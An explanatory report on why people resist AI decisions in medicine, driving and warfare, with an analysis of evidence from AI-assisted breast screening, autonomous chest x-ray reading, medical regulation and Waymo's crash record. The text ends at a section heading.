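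A better track record can change people's minds, but only if they have something to compare it with. When HealthComp and Dr Jones both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose HealthComp, but more than a quarter still preferred the doctor, who would fail five times as often.

Bigman and Gray then told other participants that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and asked each of them to rate only one decider. This time, the success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. A HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, while a doctor with a 75% success rate scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance.

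Much like those participants, a patient who hears that a program will read the scan has one machine to judge and nothing to compare it with, so an impressive accuracy figure may have little effect. A regulator who compares two crash rates has both options in view. The same person could reasonably reach different views in the two roles.

Familiarity might also make people more willing to let a machine decide. Kramer and colleagues found that people who knew more about computers making a particular kind of decision were more likely to prefer a computer for it. To test whether one caused the other, they had people read an article on kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap them. Preferences moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. However, a version of the article that mentioned neither computers' success nor their current use had about as much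 effect as one that mentioned both, so it isn't clear that familiarity caused the shift.

### The traits a job needs

Most polls ask what people are comfortable with or would permit. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, asked about fear itself. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, 10,000 in all, about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. (They did not ask about drivers or soldiers.)

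The researchers' explanation is that people fear AI in a job when they think the job needs human traits that AI can't have. To measure this mismatch, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good doctor should be, and to do the same for the other jobs. Participants then rated how much of each trait AI could show at its full potential. AI matches a trait if its rating is at least as high as the job's. For example, if someone thinks a doctor needs 90 for sincerity and AI could reach only 40, but AI meets the required level on every other trait, its match score as a doctor is seven out of eight.

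Fear, also rated from 0 to 100, fell by about one point for every extra trait that AI matched. The match score explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers, so it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular patient fears an AI doctor.

The model did far better with national averages, explaining 40% of the variation. Averaging removes much of the individual noise, such as one person's habit of rating everything highly. Some jobs also both demand more and frighten people more. When Dong and colleagues allowed for differences between jobs, the 40% fell to about 15%.

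Sincerity was a common requirement for doctors across countries. This helps explain how someone could accept that a program reads scans well and still not want it as a doctor, because skill with scans doesn't make it sincere. Dong and colleagues suggest that where people worry about sincerity, AI should support doctors rather than replace them, or medical programs should be more transparent about how they work. A country's wealth, religiosity or progress in AI did not significantly predict how much its people feared AI doctors, though 20 countries are too few to rule out a modest effect.

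Average fear across the six jobs was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. Turkey, Japan and China were also the only countries where fear did not fall as AI matched more traits. Dong and colleagues point out that chance alone should produce a few exceptions among 20 countries. But the exceptions are exactly the three least fearful countries, which is awkward for the model. Perhaps the mismatch matters only where people are already fairly worried.

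### Patients who feel like exceptions

Patients object that a machine is worse than a human at taking account of their own characteristics and circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this belief uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. A patient who holds it can accept that a program is right about most people and still expect it to be wrong about their own case.

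Longoni and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant to medical AI. Uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI will overlook what is different about a patient, no longer had an effect when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, or when the patient was somebody else.

The result for other patients is odd, because a program that ignores what is particular about people should ignore it in everyone. The objection therefore looks more like the ordinary feeling of being a special case than a judgement about software. The result also shows that uniqueness neglect can't be the whole explanation, since participants still objected to HealthComp deciding for Jason, even though he was someone else.

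Some patients worry that a program will miss something unusual about their case. This worry has some basis, because an accuracy rate is an average, and a program may do worse with a rare disease or unusual anatomy. But a doctor's accuracy is also an average, and doctors see few rare cases too. The worry is a reason to prefer a doctor only if the doctor is more likely to catch the problem.

Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resist medical AI even when it performs better than a human. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined three of the experiments, which covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had compared two providers on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning no preference. When the second provider was a computer with a better record than the human, average scores ran from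 4.64 to 5.97, which means people preferred the computer. They would have preferred an equally superior human even more strongly, and Longoni and colleagues had measured this difference as resistance.

In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) accepted that people weigh resistance against other considerations. The two sides therefore largely agree that being a machine counts against a provider but a sufficiently better record can outweigh it. The Dublin breast clinic patients are harder to reconcile with this view, because two thirds of them would prefer a radiologist even to a more accurate AI. They were real patients, and "more accurate" may have meant less to them than two success rates shown side by side would have.

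### Drivers who think they are better than average

A driver who is already very safe gains no safety from a car that is only slightly safer than average, and many people believe they drive that safely. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer among the 1,745 people analysed was 66%.

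Someone who gives that answer expects to have 34 crashes for every 100 that average drivers have. A self-driving car that halves the average crash rate would have 50, so switching to it seems to this person to raise the risk by nearly half. If they are right about their own driving, refusing makes sense.

Most people's belief that they drive more safely than average is probably wrong, although the median answer doesn't prove this by itself. If a few drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes, most drivers can be safer than the average. In a second survey, Shariff and colleagues asked people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The true median has to be 50%, but people again overrated themselves.

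Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human driver. People who thought more highly of their own driving demanded more safety. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are almost perfect.

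Half of the participants answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-hailing company such as Uber, and their answers make the 11% much less striking. People were no more willing to ride with a human than with a machine when either was 10% safer than average. A preference for the human became statistically clear only when the driver or car was at least 75% safer than average. Yet plenty of Americans ride with strangers whose driving skill they don't know. People evidently demand more safety when asked to name a minimum than they do in real life, so these figures are a poor guide to how many would refuse a robotaxi.

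Pride in one's own driving is also irrelevant for pedestrians and for people who would otherwise take a taxi, because their alternative to a self-driving car is a car driven by someone else.

### When people accept autonomous weapons

Most Americans want a person to approve any killing by an AI weapon, but experiments suggest that this view is less firm than it sounds. Earlier American studies found that support for such weapons depends on the circumstances. Many of those studies described terrorist targets, as Bigman and Gray did, which may have inflated support.

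Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). They varied what people read about targeting risks, such as the danger of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was highest in China, which was also among the least fearful countries in the survey by Dong and colleagues.

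The risk of a targeting error affected average opposition to autonomous weapons, so at least some people judge these weapons partly by their results. Others may object on absolute principle, whatever the error rate. The change in the average doesn't show how many people are in each group.

### How general is the aversion?

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 combine the results of many experiments. Both report the preference for AI over humans as an effect size, d, which is negative when people prefer humans.

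*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) analysed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each type of decision on whether AI seemed more capable than people and whether the decision called for a personal approach. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and no personal approach was needed (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people are reluctant to have AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it performs well, because they consider the task personal.

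This theory fits well with uniqueness neglect, but it is less useful for cars and weapons. Braking for a pedestrian requires no personal touch, so the theory predicts that people will welcome any car they believe drives better than a human. Bigman and Gray's scores for driving could then reflect doubts about skill, since participants had no information about how well the program drove. For weapons, the prediction depends largely on what counts as personal. MIT Sloan's description includes "human sensitivity", and if deciding whom to kill requires that, the theory looks much like mind perception.

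Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, covered 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21. That is a small effect. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, someone judging a human would give a higher rating than someone judging an AI about 56 times in 100, compared with 87 in Bigman and Gray's driving study. The average varied with the kind of decision:

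| Kind of decision | Average d | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.21 | 440 |
| Transport | −0.80 | 7 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Business operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| Serious consequences | −0.28 | 162 |
| Minor consequences | −0.17 | 278 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 | 86 |

The average effect is small, even though some effects are very large, because it combines very different results. Nearly two thirds of them concern decisions with minor consequences, and in some experiments people preferred the AI, which pulls the average towards zero. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. Of the six Bigman and Gray results listed earlier, the four for driving, parole and drone strikes are below −1.20, and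 the two for surgery are within the range.

High stakes alone don't explain the objection, since the difference between serious and minor consequences was small enough to be chance. Bigman and Gray combined high stakes with a moral dilemma and a machine that had complete control. They asked whether it was permissible for the machine to decide, which is a harsher test than asking whether people would take its advice. The transport figure comes from only seven results, too few to rely on as evidence of a special fear of driverless cars, although it appears to support one. There was no military category.

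Aversion has also shrunk, averaging −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 on. In the later studies, people no longer judged humans to be more competent than AI (d = 0.02), but they still felt more favourably towards humans (d = −0.17). In Gallup's polls, Americans similarly came to rate AI's skills more highly but like it less. Bigman and Gray's experiments date from before most people had used a chatbot, and the gaps might well be smaller if someone repeated them now.

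### What a short story on a screen leaves out

Participants in most of these experiments read a few sentences about an imaginary machine and answered questions about it. Bigman and Gray paid their participants 20 or 30 cents. None of the participants was ill or faced a long wait for a radiologist, and none lost anything by turning down the better option. All the decisions concerned strangers, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion might be weaker or stronger in people with something at stake.

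The stories in these experiments also give people information they would never have in real life. Participants read that HealthComp has a 95% success rate and have no reason to doubt it. A real patient would want to know who measured that rate and whether the seller paid for the study. Someone who distrusts a real hospital's program may in fact distrust the hospital, and these experiments can't detect that.

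Field studies could help, but they produced only 21 of the 440 results in the review by Zehnle and colleagues. The review's detailed results give little support to the claim in its summary that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. The average effect was −0.25 in field studies and −0.21 elsewhere, and neither real incentives nor measuring actual behaviour made a significant difference. So there is no good evidence that the aversion vanishes in real life, though few studies have tested it there.

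### Dignity and the number of deaths

Psychology can explain why people object to a machine deciding, but that doesn't settle whether they are right to object. Woods (2022), a legal scholar, thinks they are mostly wrong. He argues that people routinely prefer humans to machines that perform better, on the roads and in courts, hospitals and the military, and that this bias "is bad for us". If a machine would kill fewer people, insisting on a human means accepting extra deaths because of a feeling.

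Opponents of autonomous weapons have an objection that applies even if the machines make no mistakes. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, stated the principle in a press release that Bigman and Gray quote: "Decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines." One common defence of this principle appeals to dignity. Killing a person is so grave that whoever makes the decision ought to recognise the target as a human being. A machine can't do this. It matches sensor readings to a profile, so it treats the person as an item that meets the criteria. On this view, the victim is wronged even if the strike is lawful and accurate.

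But soldiers have long killed people without considering them individually. A landmine can kill whoever steps on it years after it was laid, and an artillery crew fires at coordinates and may never see who was there. If dignity requires a person to consider each victim, then mines, artillery and most aerial bombing violate it too. A pacifist might welcome that conclusion, but for anyone else the argument has no special force against AI.

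Defenders of the dignity argument could perhaps require only that a person decides to attack a particular place at a particular time, for reasons that apply to whoever is there. Artillery can pass this test, because an officer has chosen the target and can call off the attack if civilians arrive. Mines fail it, and so does an autonomous weapon that searches a whole district for a week, because nobody has decided to attack the people it eventually finds. But a weapon that an officer releases against a column of tanks a minute before impact seems to pass, even though it selects the individual tank itself. This version of the argument is easier to defend. It supports limits on how widely and for how long such weapons may search, and probably a stricter rule for weapons that search for people matching a profile, but it doesn't support a ban on every weapon that selects its own target.

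Human decisions also often fall short of the ideal. A frightened soldier who shoots at a moving shape shows the victim no more respect than a sensor does. Civilians in a war zone might prefer the weapon less likely to kill them, whether or not a person decides when it fires. It would be strange to expose them to a greater risk of death for the sake of their own dignity.

In war, the argument that machines reduce deaths is weaker because deaths per strike can fall while total deaths rise. Suppose a hundred strikes chosen by humans kill ten civilians, and a hundred chosen by a machine kill five. If the machine makes targets so easy to find that an army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons by counting lives has to include those lost in attacks that would otherwise never have happened.

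The dignity objection applies much less to medicine and driving. A program that misses a tumour hasn't selected anyone to die, and neither has a car that brakes too late. Patients can also agree to let a program read their scans, whereas nobody agrees to let one target them with a missile. Pedestrians don't agree to share the road with robotaxis, but the same is true of drunk drivers. In these two fields, Woods' argument is hard to reject if its premise is true, which can be checked by counting missed cancers and crashes.

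## Does AI make diagnosis safer?

Doctors often get diagnoses wrong, so AI can make mistakes and still be an improvement. About 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because of diagnostic errors, according to an estimate in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning. The fair comparison for a medical AI is therefore the human benchmark, the error rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions. By that standard, AI has helped radiologists find more breast cancers. There is less evidence on AI working without a doctor, and most of it is about identifying clearly normal scans.

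### A trial with 105,934 women

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening to one of two ways of having their scans read. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each scan's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

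The radiologists could see the score as they worked. After reading a higher-risk scan, they turned on the program's marks on suspicious spots. The researchers hoped the scores would make radiologists look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so most needed just one radiologist.

| Outcome | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no AI |
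|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and did 44% fewer readings. They raised only seven more false alarms. The increase in cancers found is too large to attribute to chance. However, the results come from one country, one program and one make of scanner, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience.

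### Cancers found between screenings

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. That is about 11 fewer cases among some 53,000 women.

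MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. This is sensible when the new method has another advantage, such as saving nearly half of the reading work. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI, or a ratio of 1.20. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with roughly anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The whole range is below 1.20, so reading with AI passed the test.

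But the range also includes 1.00, which would mean no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives the range in absolute terms, from 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.70 fewer. In a group of this size, that is from 15 more cases to 37 fewer.

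The 12% reduction could therefore be due to chance. Lund University, which ran the trial, still announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up afterwards. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Chance may explain part of this gap. The rest is probably a mixture of cancers that would have been found at a later screening and overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer early may save a life, but a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer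 goes through treatment she doesn't need.

The kinds of cancer found don't settle which explanation matters more. With AI, radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without it. They didn't find more of the low-grade growths inside the milk ducts that cause most concern about overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I cancers, which tend to grow slowly.

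Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Finding an overdiagnosed cancer, one that would never have caused harm, raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows whether the method saves lives.

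At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test AI alone. The program labelled 655 scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to call back women with these scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9%. If the program had called back everyone who scored 10, about 3,800 women would have returned for tests, more than three times as many as actually did.

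### Clearing scans without a radiologist

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). He would have radiologists read only the breast screening scans that AI flags as abnormal. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death", according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*.

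A trial with 31,301 women came close to testing Katz's idea. Two radiologists read every scan in the ordinary way. In a parallel procedure, AI cleared low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI procedure found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary reading, and cut radiologists' work by 64%, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer (2026). Radiologists read only about a third of the scans in the AI procedure, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

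The AI procedure also called back almost 15% more women, and the trial failed to show that this increase was acceptably small. All the increase came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, with about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer found. With three-dimensional scans, neither recalls nor detection changed much.

Suhail's prediction doesn't fit these results, at least for breast screening. But AI can't find a cancer in a scan that it clears, so the extra cancers must have come from the scans that two radiologists read with its help. A hospital that let AI clear scans and also cut the number of radiologists reading each remaining scan would have no reason to expect the same gain.

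AI has also made positive diagnoses by itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program checked 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, which can cause blindness, with no specialist reading the images. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Both results met the targets set with the FDA, but the program still missed about one case in eight.

### How often is a "normal" chest x-ray wrong?

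A program that clears chest x-rays has to rule out many diseases at once. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, combined 11 studies of such programs and put their overall sensitivity at 97.8%. The individual studies varied a great deal:

| Where | Abnormal x-rays wrongly cleared | Sensitivity | Share of "normal" results that were wrong |
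|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, routine checks | 290 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,100 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa checks | 749 | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| India, general population | 1,011 | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The Netherlands, hospital patients | 18 | 92.0% | 1 in 49 |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 299 | 97.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Copenhagen region, hospital patients | 10 | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

(Vasilev and colleagues worked out most of these counts from published accuracy rates, so they are approximate. The last column follows from the counts.)

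In India, the program missed a third of the abnormal x-rays, yet only one "normal" result in 1,000 was wrong, because very few people had an abnormality. In the Copenhagen test, the program missed less than 1% of the abnormal x-rays, but one "normal" result in 13 was wrong, because most of those patients had an abnormality. A hospital that advertises only one of these figures can make a program look much safer than it is.

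*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, includes an even smaller example. A program checked 346 emergency chest x-rays for collapsed lungs, and 99.7% of its all-clears were correct. There were only four collapsed lungs, and it missed one. With so few cases, a program that cleared every patient would have been right almost 99% of the time.

Moscow's 99.9% is suspicious. The review lists 260,058 abnormal x-rays there, which is exactly the number that the AI did not clear. It is also 45% of all the x-rays, in people having routine checks, while the review gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. The calculation seems to have counted every x-ray that the AI passed to a doctor as truly abnormal. If only 1% were abnormal, the same 290 misses would give a sensitivity of about 95%. (Vasilev was also the first author of the Moscow study.)

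Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these programs are ready for clinical practice. That conclusion is defensible for routine checks on mostly healthy people, where a wrong all-clear is rare. It is much weaker for hospital patients, although some of the missed abnormalities may have been minor. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that researchers don't agree on what a "normal" x-ray is.

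An x-ray correctly read as normal can still mislead if nobody considers the patient's symptoms. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the x-ray looks clear.

### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can outscore doctors on written cases. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% when they could consult GPT-4, a model released in 2023, and 74% when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are considerably stronger, so the gap on such cases has probably grown.

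A written case is easier to diagnose than a real patient in one important way, because somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the answers. Real patients forget or leave out symptoms, and sometimes mention the important one only at the end of the visit. The 92% is therefore good evidence that a model can reason from the facts of a case, but little evidence of whether it can get those facts from a frightened person in a clinic. Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with AI.

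High scores can also mislead. Stanford researchers found that leading models could do well on tests about chest x-rays without receiving the x-rays, according to Futurism. The models gave detailed explanations of findings in images they had never seen. Questions that a model can answer without the image don't measure how well it reads images, which is a serious problem for the tests. The finding doesn't establish how often the same models make mistakes when they do have the image.

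By June 2026, US radiology practices were already using related AI programs in approved research studies to draft whole reports, although the FDA had authorised none of them, according to a news article reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). Hartford HealthCare planned to try one in its emergency departments and intensive care units. A radiologist still checks the drafts, so this use will not show how safe the programs would be without that check.

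### New hospitals and different patients

A program can become less accurate when it is used in a hospital whose patients, scanners or record-keeping differ from those it learned from. Sánchez gives the example of a program that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, it scored only 0.63 on a standard measure. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rate the one with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

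An AI's accuracy can also fall within a single hospital when its scanners, patients or diagnostic rules change. Nash and colleagues call this "drift", and warn that it becomes harder to notice when radiologists stop reading the images. Hospitals normally find reporting mistakes by comparing two doctors' reports, but when AI reports on scans alone, there may be no second report to compare.

Errors may also be more common in some groups of patients. According to Nash and colleagues, some studies have found that chest x-ray programs are less sensitive for people from minority ethnic groups. This can be hard to see in an average. Suppose a program catches 97% of cancers in nine tenths of patients and 87% in the other tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 96%, but people in the smaller group are more than four times as likely to have a cancer missed.

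MASAI can't show whether Transpara has this problem, because the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The trial did report results by cancer type. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without AI found 40. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it went in the opposite direction from the overall result and would be worth checking in a larger trial.

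Few of these studies also measured whether doctors make more errors with some groups of patients than others, so they don't establish whether a program is less fair than the doctors it would replace.

### The same mistake in many hospitals

A second radiologist may notice a kind of shadow that the first tends to overlook, which is a large part of the reason for having two readers. Running a second copy of the same AI program doesn't add this check, because both copies produce the same result from the same image. The program will therefore overlook the same kinds of shadow at every hospital that has installed it.

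A single software fault could harm many patients. Vara reports that more than half of Germany's breast screening programme uses its software, which processes over 250,000 screenings a month. Suppose all those scans went through its new mode for clearing normal scans, and about 5 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that radiologists would find. That would be 1,250 cancers a month. If a faulty update caused the program to clear 5% of them, more than 60 women a month would get a false all-clear. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year sees about 25 such cancers, so even one who missed them all would miss fewer in a year than the faulty program would in a month.

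Updates can change a program's behaviour considerably, so good results from one version don't guarantee good results from the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a program for reading mammograms. The newer version did better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving its top risk score to 93.5% of them, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

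Software also has the advantage that a company can correct a known fault everywhere at once, whereas thousands of doctors can't unlearn a bad habit overnight. Finding the fault is harder. Vara's monitoring system tracks scanners and daily performance at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if anything moves outside set limits.

Such a system should catch a sudden change, such as the program clearing twice as many scans because of a new scanner. It is less likely to catch a program that has always missed one rare kind of tumour, because nothing changes from day to day. Doctors find the missed cancers months or years later, when the women develop symptoms or return for screening. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random selection of the x-rays that AI has cleared. If one in 1,000 of those x-rays has been wrongly cleared, radiologists would have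 to read about 1,000 to find one mistake.

### Handing over in stages

Regulators have begun to delegate medical decisions a step at a time. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. (Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for long-term conditions.)

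This staged design is sensible for low-risk products such as acne cream, but small numbers of patients can't rule out rare mistakes. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. A program that wrongly cleared one x-ray in 1,000 would more likely than not get through 500 without a mistake. For decisions that can kill, the early stages would need to be much longer.

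Vara and Oxipit hold European certificates that allow their AI to clear normal scans on its own. Nash and colleagues explain that in the United Kingdom a human must sign the report, so autonomous reporting is illegal however accurate the program is.

The European Union's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The EU's separate law on medical devices already applies to medical AI, and Vara's certificate falls under that law. Because of the delay, though, hospitals can start using software that clears scans alone more than a year before the new duties begin.

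Vara says its monitoring system provides the continuous human oversight that the Act will require. A system that automatically returns scans to radiologists is a useful safeguard, but it is human oversight only if a person watches it and can step in. Even then, that person would oversee the program's general performance, and nobody would have looked at a particular woman's scan.

### Which patients have reason to worry?

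In the 43-country survey, sick patients were warier of AI than healthy ones, and the chest x-ray results give them some reason to be. About one in 1,000 of the software's "normal" results was wrong among people having routine checks, compared with between one in 49 and one in 13 among hospital patients in the studies listed here.

The fear of being an exception that a program overlooks also has some basis, at least for people from groups that were rare in its training data. The best response would be for hospitals to publish error rates by group, for both the program and their own radiologists.

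The record gives much less support to a fear of having AI involved at all. In MASAI, two radiologists without AI found 76 fewer cancers than radiologists who used it, and the interval cancers gave no sign that AI made screening less safe. A woman who insists on having no AI may avoid an overdiagnosis, but she may also lose the chance to have a dangerous tumour found early. (Whether doctors start to trust AI too much, or lose skill by relying on it, is a separate worry.)

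The choice is different again where there aren't enough doctors. Nash and colleagues report that about 330,000 x-rays in the UK had been waiting more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to AI was a long wait, which can let a cancer grow. Even if AI issued no reports alone, it could shorten the wait for suspicious x-rays by moving them to the front of the queue.

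## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same cities. This is stronger evidence for letting a machine act alone than anything in medicine, where a doctor usually stayed involved. But the record covers only one company and is still too short to establish a death rate.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than people would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. By the end of June the total was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo put the reductions at 95% and 82%. As numbers of crashes, they look like this:

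| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

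(Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. The numbers in the first three rows follow from its percentages.)

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because even a very good driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more somebody ran into it from another direction. Fault was mixed or unclear in four. Waymo wrote the crash reports, though, and the other drivers might describe some of the crashes differently.

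### How the benchmark works

The human benchmark here is an estimate of how many crashes people would have had driving the same miles in the same places. Waymo's researchers start with police records from the counties where its cars operate and official estimates of how far people drive there. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

They then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars that have each gone 100 miles hit each other, the police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's crash rate is like each driver's, because it covers only the miles its own cars have driven. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the police's count of crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

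Crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so the researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Finally, they correct for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own to NHTSA. The researchers therefore divide the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. They don't adjust the rates for crashes that set off an airbag or cause a serious injury in this way.

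Most of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes remains without the correction. The benchmark would fall from 1,024 crashes to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, used this method. It sorted crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has changed little since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

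### The insurers' analysis

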